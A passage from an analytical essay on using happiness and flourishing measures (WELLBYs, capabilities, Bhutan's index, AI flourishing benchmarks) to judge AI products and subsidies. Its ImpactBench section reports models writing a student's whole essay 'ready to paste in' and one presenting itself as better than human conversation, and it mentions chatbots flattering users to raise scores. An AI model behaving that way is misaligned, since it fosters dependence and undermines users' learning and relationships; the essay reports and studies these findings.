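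| Activity | Average score | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Socialising | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Watching television | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Looking after their children | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Working | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Commuting | 2.6 | 1.6 |

A single question is enough to measure life satisfaction: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays, from 0 to 10?" The polling company Gallup asks a close variant in nearly every country, asking people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. Between 2017 and 2019 the average was 7.8 in Finland, 6.9 in the United States, 3.6 in India and 2.6 in Afghanistan. Despite these large differences between countries, 78 per cent of the world's variation in life satisfaction is among people in the same country.

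The two kinds of measure can give conflicting results. The women in Texas enjoyed looking after their children less than watching television, but presumably few of them thought their lives would be better with more television and no children. Similarly, the widower who talks to a companion app might enjoy every evening but rate his life lower than he did a year ago, and a regulator who measured only how much he enjoyed his evenings would approve the app.

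Layard and De Neve use both life satisfaction and momentary measures of happiness, but mainly life satisfaction. It covers more than a day or two, and officials can understand it because they could answer the question themselves. It also lets each person decide how much health, money or family matters to the total, whereas an analyst would choose the weights in an index. Momentary measures are better for brief experiences, such as a country walk.

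However, the preference for life satisfaction weakens the link with the original argument, which relied on good experiences being self-evidently good. Life satisfaction includes a judgement, as Layard and De Neve acknowledge, so maximising it is not quite maximising what Bentham had in mind.

Self-reports of life satisfaction and of feelings are both noisy. When researchers asked people the same questions two weeks apart, the answers from the two occasions correlated at 0.55 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for the balance of positive and negative feelings (1 would be perfect agreement). But people's answers also correlate with their friends' ratings of them and with activity in certain parts of the brain. These measures are therefore suitable for comparing groups of thousands, where much of the noise averages out, but not for deciding whether a product has helped one particular user.

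### The WELLBY and its price

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. The British government puts a price on it so that officials can compare gains in happiness with costs. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, issued in 2021, recommends £13,000 per WELLBY, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, all in 2019 prices.

According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the bottom of the range is meant to be consistent with the value the government already placed on a year of life in full health. The top comes from academic estimates of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. The central figure is the midpoint, a compromise between the two methods rather than a separate measurement.

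The WELLBY value in the Treasury's 2021 supplementary guidance was still the official figure in mid-2026. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the February edition of its manual for appraising public spending, defines the WELLBY and refers readers to that guidance for its value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that when an MP asked in June about plans to update the guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 text.

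Suppose a course for lonely adults reaches 2,000 people, and a good trial finds that it raises their life satisfaction by 0.3 points for two years. The benefit is 2,000 × 0.3 × 2 = 1,200 WELLBYs. At £13,000 each, these are worth £15.6 million, with an official range of £12 million to £19.2 million. If the course costs £14 million, the benefit exceeds the cost at the central value but not at the lowest. An analyst would also discount later years because the future is uncertain. At 1.5 per cent a year, the second year's 600 WELLBYs count as 591.

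The UK government used the method in a 2022 strategy to estimate that raising life satisfaction to the national average in the quarter of places where it is lowest would be worth between £57 billion and £92 billion, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*. Scottish Government evaluators have used it to value moving people from unemployment into work, which raises life satisfaction even after allowing for the extra income.

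Estimating a policy's effect on wellbeing is a bigger problem than pricing it. HM Treasury wants evidence that the policy caused the change, ideally from a randomised trial, and acknowledges that few such trials have measured wellbeing. Some benefits, such as a marginal improvement in road safety, are too small or uncertain to affect anyone's rating of their life. A trip to the cinema makes people happy for an evening but probably leaves their life satisfaction unchanged, and the guidance has no standard price for momentary happiness. Many digital products, unlike the course for lonely adults, also affect momentary happiness more than life satisfaction.

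Estimates from life satisfaction can also differ from what people say they would pay. In an example from the guidance, analysts used the life satisfaction of people whose homes had flooded with sewage to value the harm at about £145,000 per property. When customers of the same water company valued a reduction in the risk of such flooding, the figure was about £101,500. Treasury analysts suggest that the figures differ partly because the customers had to imagine the flooding.

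### Adding up happiness

The WELLBY uses the simplest aggregation rule, addition. Three extra points each for 200 people are worth the same as 0.3 points each for 2,000, and a point lost cancels a point gained. The companion app therefore passes, with 180 points gained and 100 lost.

Some people who accept happiness as the goal reject the rule of simply adding up everyone's scores. Layard and De Neve compare two people who score 8 and 2 with two people who both score 5. The total is 10 in both cases, but many people would prefer the second. One way to reflect this preference is to give each additional point less value the happier a person already is. If the value of a person's happiness is the square root of their score, for example, the unequal pair comes to 4.24 and the equal pair to 4.47. A more extreme rule, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the least happy person. Layard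 and De Neve recommend starting with the simple sum and then checking whether the decision would change under other rules. They do not think science can settle which rule is right.

Adding up happiness also seems to permit treating a few people terribly to benefit many. In a standard example, pushing a man off a bridge would stop a train and save five lives. Layard and De Neve reply that people would feel differently about their own lives in a society that allowed this, so a government that wants happiness has to establish rules and legal rights. This is a reasonable defence of most rights, but it makes each right depend on a prediction about how people would feel without it. That prediction is least reliable when there are few victims and nobody else expects to become one.

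### The Oxford proposal for AI subsidies

In 2026 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt, Daria Onitiu and Netta Weinstein proposed making happiness a condition of public support for AI companies. *Rethinking EU AI policy* (2026) argues that the European Union concentrates on reducing the risks of AI, and that a less harmful technology is not necessarily a beneficial one. Wachter and Mittelstadt work on technology regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute. Royal Society Open Science accepted the full article, *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy* (2026), in August.

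Their justification is that the public already subsidises AI companies through tax breaks, direct funding and privileged access to public land, water, electricity and data. They also count deregulation as a subsidy, because people give up legal protection for the industry's benefit. In Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*, Wachter cites weaker rules on data protection, labour, the environment, liability and discrimination. She describes the public as "in all but name a shareholder" that gets little in return, because governments support AI mainly for economic growth, which may not reach most people.

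The proposal would make happiness a third goal of EU policy on AI, alongside protecting rights and promoting innovation. Before granting or extending a subsidy, officials would require the company to predict measurable gains in public happiness, and they would later hold it accountable for delivering them.

This rule requires companies to produce a benefit, which is the hardest kind of outcome rule to write. It is easier to defend as a condition of a subsidy than as a condition of permission to sell, because no company has a right to public money and a company that dislikes the condition can decline the subsidy. This defence works better for grants and tax breaks than for deregulation. When a legislature weakens a law for a whole industry, no single company applies for the change, and officials cannot reverse it only for the company that made its users miserable.

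The invented trial of the companion app shows how hard it could be to hold companies accountable. The app raised life satisfaction by an average of 0.08 points across 1,000 users. If that gain lasts for six months, it comes to 40 WELLBYs, or £520,000 at the British price. Suppose the company had predicted this gain and received £500,000. Given the trial's margin of error, the true result could be anything from £650,000 of harm to £1.69 million of benefit, so officials could not tell whether the company had kept its promise.

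The effect of general-purpose AI on happiness is even harder to measure, because a trial needs a comparison group and few people are left to form one when most of a country already uses a chatbot. National life satisfaction also responds to unemployment, illness and war, which makes it hard to attribute a change to AI. A regulator could stagger a product's release across regions, or ask for separate predictions about particular uses, such as tutoring in schools. It would also have to survey people who live near data centres, who may be harmed by them without using the product.

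Companies would have an incentive to overstate their predictions if the penalty for missing them were small. To correct the same habit among public officials, HM Treasury requires them to reduce the benefits they forecast, preferably by the average error in earlier forecasts. An AI company with no earlier forecasts would have to accept a correction based on its competitors' record. Companies would also be tempted to raise the score without improving anyone's life, for example with a chatbot that flatters its users.

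### Happiness or its causes

Wachter and colleagues draw on psychological research to identify three determinants of happiness, rather than relying on a general notion of it. They think AI threatens all three.

Relatedness is the need for lasting bonds with other people and a connection with nature. Chatbots that imitate empathy may reduce opportunities for human relationships, and data centres may restrict access to land and water. Competence is the ability to act effectively and meet challenges, which people may lose if they let generative AI do their work. Students are a particular concern. Autonomy means endorsing one's own actions and not feeling pushed into them. Flattering chatbots and new forms of advertising threaten it.

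These determinants could be more useful to a regulator than life satisfaction. A school's AI tutor might have no detectable effect on how pupils rate their lives, but a test could show within a term whether they had become worse at writing an essay without help. However, a determinant and happiness can diverge. Suppose users of a writing assistant become happier and less competent, and remain so for years. If competence matters only because it causes happiness, the regulator should approve the product. A regulator that refuses because users have lost a skill is treating competence as good in itself, and has therefore adopted an objective list.

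Layard and De Neve include love, mastery and autonomy in their list of human needs, but they treat these as causes of wellbeing and leave them out of their measure of it. They also leave out whether people feel their activities are worthwhile, because they regard virtue as a means to happiness. They point out that Nazis, too, felt that what they did was worthwhile.

Other psychologists include the same items in well-being itself. The three determinants are the basic needs in Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. They also closely resemble three of Carol Ryff's six components of well-being, which *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) lists as positive relations, environmental mastery, autonomy, purpose, personal growth and self-acceptance. In addition, Wachter and colleagues want subsidised AI to strengthen fundamental rights, which a happiness score does not capture.

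The Oxford proposal is therefore justified by happiness, but in practice it could easily become a target that covers other goods too. It would remain a happiness target if officials used the determinants as early warnings and based their decisions on measured happiness. If a company had to reach a minimum score on each determinant, the proposal would belong with the indices that protect several goods separately.

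### The experience machine

If only happiness matters, it should not matter whether the things that make people happy are real. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they wanted. While connected to it, the person would float in a tank and believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. He inferred that they care about more than how their lives feel, and that they want to actually do certain things and be a certain kind of person.

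Layard and De Neve reply to Nozick's experience machine by reversing the choice. They imagine a person who is enjoying life in the machine and can leave it for a real life of solitary confinement in a cell full of rats. Most people would presumably stay. But this shows only that a real life can be bad enough to make the machine preferable, and Nozick could agree with that.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard ran a fairer version of Nozick's machine experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that their present life was a simulation, and that they could either stay in it or return to reality. When he told them that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46 per cent did, and when he told them that in reality they were rich artists in Monaco, 50 per cent did. If people refused Nozick's machine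 purely because they valued reality, far more of these students should have left. De Brigard concluded that people tend to prefer the life they have, which is the same status quo bias that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is designed to detect.

His results weaken Nozick's argument without establishing that happiness is all that matters. About half the students chose to leave a familiar life for an unknown one, plausibly because it was real, though nobody had told them it would be happier. The experiment measures what people want, and a hedonist can say that they are wrong about what is good for them.

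The companion app is a mild version of the machine, since the widower half believes the program cares about him. Measuring life satisfaction gives him some protection, because he may rate his life lower if he realises that nobody was listening, but none if he never finds out. Connecticut's rule that companions must not claim to be human protects him whether or not he finds out, but someone who wants only to maximise happiness would support the rule only while honest companions made people happier than deceptive ones.

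### Adapting to bad conditions

People who have been poor or ill for years may get used to it, stop hoping for anything better, and report being fairly satisfied. The economist Amartya Sen used this to argue against measuring welfare by happiness, since a government that did so could conclude that these people need little help.

Layard and De Neve accept that people adapt but deny that this weakens the case for redistribution. The rich adapt too, so if a government moves money from the rich to the poor, the poor gain less happiness than expected and the rich lose less, leaving the balance about the same. They also note that people adapt poorly to some conditions, including chronic pain, mental illness, imprisonment and constant noise, and conclude that these should get priority. People often adapt poorly to unemployment as well. Layard and De Neve's *Wellbeing* reports that losing a job reduces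 life satisfaction about as much as the death of a spouse, and that some people have not recovered years later, even after finding work.

The reply is good for transfers of money, if rich and poor adapt to a similar degree. It is less convincing for a woman whose family never let her go to school and who rates her life at 7 because she has never considered an alternative. Under a happiness target, she counts as doing well. Layard could say that she is doing well, and that education should go first to people it would make happier. Sen would say that she has been wronged whatever her score. More data on how she feels will not resolve this, because they disagree about whether her feelings are the right thing to measure.

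The timing of a regulator's measurements also matters because people adapt. A trial that ends after six months may record the pleasure of a new companion before it wears off, or the distress of losing a skill before people stop missing it. Following users for several years would show which changes last, but not whether people are still worse off for a loss they no longer notice.

### How people read the scale

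WELLBYs assume, as HM Treasury openly states, that moving from 3 to 4 is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same for everybody. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that survey answers cannot support such assumptions. The answers rank people but do not show how far apart they are. Anyone may therefore stretch or compress parts of the scale while keeping the order the same, and doing so can change which of two groups is happier on average.

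Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another town half the people answer 4 and half answer 7. The difference in happiness between a 6 and a 7 might be larger than one unit, so that an answer of 7 stands for 9 units of happiness.

| | Average of the answers | Average if a 7 stands for 9 units |
|---|---|---|
| First town (all 6) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second town (half 4, half 7) | 5.5 | 6.5 |

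The first town is happier according to the answers, the second is happier on the stretched scale, and nothing in the survey shows which ranking is right. Bond and Lang re-examined nine prominent areas of happiness research, including Easterlin's finding about income, and reversed the standard result in each with a stretch they considered plausible.

The companion app's net gain also depends on how much happiness a point represents at different levels of the scale. The 100 users who lost a point were mostly isolated people, who probably started low. If a point at the low end represents more than 1.8 times as much happiness as a point for the other users, the net gain becomes a net loss.

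Layard and De Neve defend the scale with an experiment in which people rated their lives twice. Their answers shifted by about the same amount wherever they were on the scale. This suggests that neighbouring points are equally easy to tell apart, which makes the intervals equal by Layard and De Neve's definition. A critic could accept the result and still doubt that equally noticeable differences are equal amounts of happiness. Translation is a further problem for comparisons between countries, though Layard and De Neve point out that French-speaking Swiss people answer much like other Swiss people and differently from the French.

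In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald tested whether people's satisfaction ratings predict their later behaviour, using about 700,000 observations of people in Germany, Britain and Australia collected over four decades. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave later. A single rating predicted these actions better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person. The relationship was roughly linear, so each one-point drop in satisfaction went with a similar rise in the likelihood of leaving.

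That is hard to explain if people use the scale arbitrarily, and it makes extreme stretches unlikely. It doesn't refute Bond and Lang, because the likelihood of leaving a job need not rise in proportion to unhappiness. A regulator can still use an imperfect scale by recalculating the result under several moderate stretches. If a product benefits people at every level of the scale, its approval should hold under most of them. But if it helps contented users and harms isolated ones, as the companion app does, approval depends on an assumption about the scale that nobody has been able to verify.

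### Who decides

A happiness target gives considerable power to the people who design the surveys and estimate effects on happiness. In *A happy choice*, the economist Paul Frijters and colleagues argue that wellbeing should be the goal of government. *Happiness economics as technocracy* (2020) responds that their approach makes three mistaken assumptions: that policy should follow from facts about the net effect of each factor on happiness, that policymaking should be centralised and run by experts, and that only people who do not value happiness could reasonably object. It calls for wellbeing science and policy that are more varied, more attentive to context and open to public participation.

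Someone who values happiness can still object to making it a regulator's target. Suppose a national ministry finds that companion apps slightly raise average life satisfaction and cost less than day centres for old people, so it tells a town to replace its day centre with the app. Local people might know that most of the centre's users are isolated, which puts them in the group the app makes unhappier. The decision would then be bad even though the national average was correct.

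A defender can reply that life satisfaction is a more democratic measure than the alternatives. Layard and De Neve stress that citizens apply their own weights to the parts of their lives, and Barrington-Leigh (2021), in *Life satisfaction and sustainability*, sees the measure as a way to make policy more accountable to people's own experience. This answers the charge for choices within a single life. But a life satisfaction rating doesn't show whether people think gains for 900 users justify losses for 100, or whether they think happiness should be the goal. Officials decide those matters unless the public is consulted in some other way.

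Critics also worry that a government concerned with feelings will interfere too much. Layard and De Neve reply that freedom is itself important to wellbeing, so a government pursuing happiness would usually offer opportunities that people could refuse. As with rights, this argument protects freedom only while the evidence shows that freedom improves wellbeing. Fabian and Pykett (2021), in *Be Happy*, look for firmer protection in "boosts", policies that build people's own ability to make decisions. A boost for users of companion apps might be a short course on noticing when the app has begun to replace their friends. Fabian and Pykett consider boosts a strict standard and expect some wellbeing policies to fall short of it.

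British officials don't simply maximise WELLBYs. HM Treasury tells them not to reject a proposal merely because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a fixed number, and leaves decision-makers to weigh the risks, the distribution of gains and losses, and any effects that have no price. A ministry can work this way when choosing between its own projects, but it is more awkward for a regulator of private companies, because the more discretion the regulator keeps, the less companies can know in advance about what they must achieve.

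## Protecting several goods: flourishing and capabilities

When British officials look beyond a benefit-cost ratio to ask who loses and what has no price, they assume that a large total benefit does not by itself justify every loss. A regulator can build the same idea into its target by defining benefit as having several parts, such as health, friendship and knowledge. A technology that ruined one of these would not count as beneficial merely because it improved the others.

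Several things can be good in themselves even if a gain in one can always make up for a loss in another. A regulator that accepts only that there are several goods needs weights to decide, for example, how much friendship outweighs how much illness. If it also thinks that gains in other goods cannot make up for some losses, it needs floors, meaning minimum levels that must be met whatever the gains elsewhere.

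The argument for floors starts from what people can do with each good. The woman who rates her life at 7 although her family never let her go to school would still be unable to read if her income rose. She could pay someone to read to her, but she would depend on that person's honesty whenever she signed a contract or took medicine.

One objection to floors is that people often trade one good for another. A deep-sea welder accepts danger for higher pay, and a surgeon gives up evenings with her children. Defenders of floors can reply that these people choose for themselves, usually from a tolerable starting point. An official who allows a product that damages users' health because it raises their incomes makes the trade for them, and may be wrong about what they would have chosen.

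### Capabilities and the quarrel over a list

Amartya Sen, who objected to happiness measures because people adapt to hardship, proposed judging lives by capabilities instead. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something a person has reason to value, such as reading, working safely or visiting family. A functioning is what the person does with that opportunity. Someone fasting for religious reasons and someone starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

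Resources alone do not show what capabilities people have. A bicycle gives transport to a person who can ride it, but not to someone with paralysed legs, or to a woman whose neighbours would punish her for cycling.

In the widower's case, the regulator would ask whether he could still visit his brother if he wanted to. If he has the bus fare, the health and a standing invitation, the app has changed his choices but left the capability intact. If his brother has given up inviting him, he has lost that capability, however content he feels. This approach partly answers the complaint that officials have no right to tell a contented man how to live, because they would protect his option to visit without making him use it. It also makes measurement harder, because a survey can count visits more easily than it can detect opportunities that nobody takes up.

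The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give them as life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Nussbaum holds that every government owes each citizen a minimum of every capability.

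Sen has refused to endorse a fixed list. He objects to a theorist settling one list for every society before the people concerned have discussed it. He accepts lists made for a particular purpose, and he helped to create the United Nations' Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income. Nussbaum replies that freedom is a poor guide unless we specify which freedoms matter, because some, such as a factory owner's freedom to pollute, deserve no protection. She also says her list is open to revision and general enough for each country to fill in the details.

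Nussbaum is right on the practical point that a regulator needs a list to enforce. Sen's objection is about who writes the list, and a legislature could meet it by adopting one after public hearings. But the dispute returns if a majority votes to leave out women's bodily integrity. Nussbaum can then say that the list is wrong, while Sen can say that the discussion was defective, perhaps because women could not speak freely. Sen would then need a standard for good discussion, which may resemble a short list of capabilities.

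### When an AI system gives a meaningful benefit

London and Heidari turned the capability approach into a formal test for AI systems. In their model, a person's resources, personal characteristics and social surroundings determine which combinations of functionings they can achieve. Reading novels, for example, requires books, literacy, adequate sight and a library within reach. An AI system benefits a person if it improves their set of options. How much the benefit matters depends on which options it improves and whose standard is used to judge them.

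| | Options compared | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weak benefit | Everything the person could do or be | The person's passing preferences |
| Meaningful benefit, through basic capabilities | Options that meet every basic minimum | Access to the central capabilities |
| Meaningful benefit, through life plans | The best options by the person's own values | The person's considered values |

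The test of improvement has the same form in each row. For every old option, the new set must contain one at least as good, and for at least one old option, it must contain one that is better. One option is better than another if it is at least as good in every respect and superior in at least one, so the test doesn't require weighting the respects against each other.

A voice-controlled speaker that lets people play music without picking up a phone gives most of them a weak benefit. London and Heidari think almost any product can meet that standard for somebody, which lets companies promise more than they deliver. A system that finds earthquake victims under collapsed buildings gives them a meaningful benefit by supporting their basic capabilities. One that builds web pages for a shopkeeper who cannot afford a developer gives her a meaningful benefit by supporting her life plan, if the shop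 is central to it.

They also require any permissible interaction to meet two conditions. It must not leave a person without any option that satisfies all the basic minimums, and it must not remove one of the person's best life plans without an equally good replacement. Weak benefits cannot excuse a breach of either condition.

Without weights, the formal definition is strict enough to rule out hidden trade-offs, but it also rules out trade-offs that people want. Suppose a scheduling assistant gives a lawyer a new option with a much better career and slightly less time with her family, and she gladly takes it. Under the definition, this is not a meaningful benefit to her life plan, because the new option does not match any old one on both counts.

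The model also has a gap that matters for companion apps, because it describes a person's options at the time of the interaction and holds their values fixed. On his first evening with the app, the widower has all the options he had before, plus one. After two years, he may have become worse at talking to people or may no longer care to. London and Heidari note, though, that people who come to rely on a system for something essential become vulnerable to its faults, and they do not intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria.

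### VanderWeele's six domains

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, took an approach that is easier to measure. He defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. His survey has two questions on each of six domains, and people answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Domain | What the two questions cover |
|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | Satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy one usually feels |
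| Physical and mental health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning and purpose | Whether one's activities are worthwhile; understanding one's purpose |
| Character | Acting to promote good; giving up happiness now for more later |
| Close relationships | Contentment with them; whether they are as satisfying as one would want |
| Financial and material stability | Worry about monthly expenses; worry about safety, food or housing |

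VanderWeele chose the first five domains because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. He added financial stability as a means of keeping the others. He makes life satisfaction half of one domain, whereas Layard and De Neve treat it as the summary of a whole life.

The Global Flourishing Study is putting these questions to about 200,000 people in 22 countries. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a $43.4 million project of Harvard, Baylor University, Gallup and the Center for Open Science. Unlike a single survey, returning to the same people in successive years lets researchers see whether a change in someone's circumstances comes before a change in how well that person is doing.

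In the first wave, Indonesia had the highest average flourishing score and Japan the lowest. Several rich countries did well on financial security but less well on meaning and relationships, a difference that a single score would hide. Life satisfaction and happiness were highest on average among older, married, retired and more educated people, and among those who attended religious services more than once a week. Adults who remembered attending services regularly as children also reported higher well-being.

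These first-wave findings are correlations. People in good health find it easier to get to a service, and contented adults may remember their childhoods differently. Local habits in answering surveys also affect comparisons between countries, since people in some cultures avoid the top of any scale. Later waves will help show what comes first, but they won't remove these differences in how people answer.

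### Turning many scores into one

A regulator that measures several goods eventually has to approve or reject a product. Suppose a town scores 90 out of 100 for health, 90 for income and 10 for relationships. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three, which gives 63. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, which gives 43. A regulator could also use the lowest score, 10.

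| Rule | Scores of 90, 90 and 10 | After the 10 rises to 20 | After a 90 rises to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63 | 67 | 67 |
| Geometric mean | 43 | 55 | 45 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The arithmetic mean hides the collapse in relationships, because a town with 63 on everything would get the same result. A ten-point gain in any score also raises the mean by the same amount, so a mayor could raise it by improving health further without doing anything about relationships. The geometric mean rises much more from a gain in the weakest score than from the same gain in a stronger one. For this reason, the United Nations switched to it in 2010 for the Human Development Index.

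A geometric mean of 43 hides the fact that two of the three scores are excellent. A town with 43 on everything would get the same result, though it needs quite different help. The geometric mean also still allows a gain in one score to offset a loss in another, though the gain needed depends on the levels of both scores. Doubling one score cancels out halving another, so a fall in relationships from 20 to 10 is offset when income rises from 45 to 90. Only a score of zero cannot be offset, because it makes the whole product zero.

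A less obvious problem is that the geometric mean depends on where the scale starts. The uneven town scores 43, ahead of a town that scores 40 on everything. If the survey designers had set the zero point five points higher, every score would be five lower, and the uneven town would get 33 to the even town's 35. The ranking would reverse even though nobody's life had changed. The arithmetic mean avoids this problem because lowering every score by five lowers both towns' averages by five. Choosing a zero point is harder for friendship than for income or years of schooling, where zero has a clear meaning.

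### Bhutan's index

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index is the best-known official index of several goods. It has 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains: psychological well-being, health, education, time use, cultural diversity and resilience, good governance, community vitality, ecological diversity and resilience, and living standards.

The calculation uses cut-offs at two levels. Each indicator has a level that counts as sufficient, such as eight hours of sleep a night or six years of schooling. A tenth hour of sleep adds nothing, so nobody can use an abundance of one thing to make up for a lack of another. The index then counts a person as happy if they reach sufficiency in at least 66 per cent of the weighted indicators. Everyone else is "not yet happy". The formula is

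index = 1 − (share of people not yet happy × their average shortfall),

where the shortfall is the proportion of the weighted indicators in which a person lacks sufficiency.

In 2010 the Centre for Bhutan Studies surveyed 7,142 people and found that 59.1 per cent were not yet happy. On average, those people lacked sufficiency in 43.4 per cent of the indicators. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.257, and subtracting that from one gives a Gross National Happiness index of 0.743. A minister can raise the index by moving people over the 66 per cent line, or by giving someone still below it sufficiency in one more indicator. Further gains for people already above the line have no effect. This is a considerable improvement on an average, and because the index breaks down by domain and district, officials can see where the shortfalls are.

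The 66 per cent threshold still allows sufficiency in some domains to compensate for shortfalls in others. Bhutan's statisticians chose this threshold because people live well in different ways, and a hermit, for example, may have no use for community festivals. But six of the nine domains make up 66.7 per cent of the total weight, so a person could fall short of sufficiency on every indicator of health, education and living standards and still count as happy. The index would then ignore those shortfalls. To prevent this, Bhutan would have to make some domains compulsory, which means deciding that everyone needs health, for example, but not community festivals.

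### Scoring AI models for flourishing

Researchers have begun to apply such lists to AI. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety work resembles psychology when it studied only mental illness. The group, which includes people from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, points out that a chatbot can break no rules and still leave people worse off by flattering or distracting them. They define positive alignment as developing AI that remains safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing, in ways that respect different views of the good life and let users direct their own lives.

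The Flourishing AI Benchmark is an early attempt to measure this support. Hilliard and colleagues took VanderWeele's six domains, added faith and spirituality, and put 1,229 questions to 28 language models. More than three quarters of the questions have correct answers, and many of these come from existing tests of medicine, philosophy or moral judgement. The rest are requests for advice, and other language models grade the replies in the role of experts such as financial advisers.

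Each dimension gets three marks: accuracy on factual questions, quality of advice on that dimension, and quality of answers to other questions that touch on it. For example, a reply about pensions that suggests talking to one's spouse can earn marks for relationships. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of its three marks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area could not hide weakness in another.

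OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 against a target of 90 that the benchmark's developers call somewhat arbitrary. Its scores ranged from 88 for finances to 43 for faith. The arithmetic mean of its seven scores is 73, so using the geometric mean lowered a very uneven result by less than two points. With seven dimensions, one score has to be far worse than 43 before the geometric mean falls well below the arithmetic mean. The marking scheme also gives the minimum score to both harmful advice and unhelpful refusals, which most regulators would want to distinguish.

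Gloo, the company behind the benchmark, had tested 36 models by June 2026, and the best scored 83 or 84 (Gloo, *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report*, 2026).

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations of up to six turns, because real users talk to a chatbot for longer than one question. It collects 809 measures of behaviour from 26 benchmarks, including the one from Gloo. For 460 of these, a model passes by doing something helpful, such as encouraging a user to see friends, and for the other 349 by avoiding something harmful, such as claiming to love the user.

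For each measure, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model played the user, based on a description of the person and their goal, and was instructed to apply pressure at set points. For example, a student might mention a deadline in the third turn and demand the finished essay. A third model read the transcript and judged whether the behaviour had occurred. A majority of human experts agreed with it in 83 per cent of the cases they reviewed.

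Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the helpful behaviour 68.7 per cent of the time and avoided the harmful behaviour 53.1 per cent of the time. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16 per cent of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a student's entire psychology essay and offered it as "ready to paste in", although it later refused to invent citations. When a simulated user complained about their sister's unwanted advice, Gemini 3.7 Flash presented itself as a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation".

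The ten models' pass rates were within 16 percentage points of one another on helpful behaviour but 39 points apart on avoiding harm. Averaging the two rates would have obscured the difference that matters most for choosing between the models.

### Return on Flourishing

*Optimising for Flourishing*, which Ruan, Teubner and Bremen published in August 2026, proposes a way to score a whole investment, rather than just a model as a benchmark does. It describes each person by six numbers, called the flourishing state vector, for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Planetary well-being includes clean air and a stable climate. The paper pairs surveys with records that organisations already hold, such as sickness absence, because surveys are too slow and costly for most companies deploying AI.

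The total, F, is a weighted sum of the six dimensions, with weights that add up to one. Return on Flourishing is the change in F divided by the resources invested, like a financial return. The paper also puts weights on people, so that gains to the worst off can count for more. It uses the same symbol for both sets of weights, but a regulator would have to choose each set separately.

The three researchers want to prevent gains in one dimension from concealing serious losses in another, but their weighted sum allows this. Suppose a city scores 60 on all six dimensions and weights them equally, so its total is 60. An AI programme raises financial well-being to 90 and cuts relational well-being to 36, which brings the total to 61. If the programme cost £10 million, its return is 0.1 points per million pounds, which is positive despite the large fall in relational well-being.

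They know this, and so they treat a positive return as necessary but not sufficient. A company should normally expand a project only if it also passes four other checks:

- no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold
- no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss
- the result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods
- the project does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

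The checks catch the city's programme only if someone sets them well. The relational score of 36 fails a threshold of 40 but passes one of 35, even though it has fallen 24 points, because a threshold sets a minimum score and doesn't limit the size of a drop. The check on weights works better here. If relationships count for 0.25 and each other dimension for 0.15, the programme lowers the total by 1.5 points, so its success depended on the equal weights. The check on groups could also stop the programme if officials have decided beforehand what loss is unacceptable.

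The safeguards can repair most of the damage, but they do so by overriding the sum. Hard cases then depend on the thresholds, which the paper leaves to public participation, ethical requirements and local deliberation. That is reasonable, but it means the formula determines much less of the answer than its precision suggests.

The paper illustrates the checks with a hypothetical company that introduces generative AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months, starting in some units so that the others can serve as a comparison. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. The company would then have to redesign the project before extending it, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through higher pay.

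Two difficulties remain after the safeguards. First, dividing by cost favours small projects. A £10,000 scheme that raised the city's total by 0.01 would return one point per million pounds, ten times the return of the large programme, but with a hundredth of the gain. Second, the paper suggests an objective for AI systems themselves, which is to maximise a weighted sum of flourishing and profit or some similar output. That sum has no floors, so a system could accept less flourishing for more profit. This objective is also hard to reconcile with the paper's warning against treating Return on Flourishing as an autonomous objective.

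### Who chooses the list

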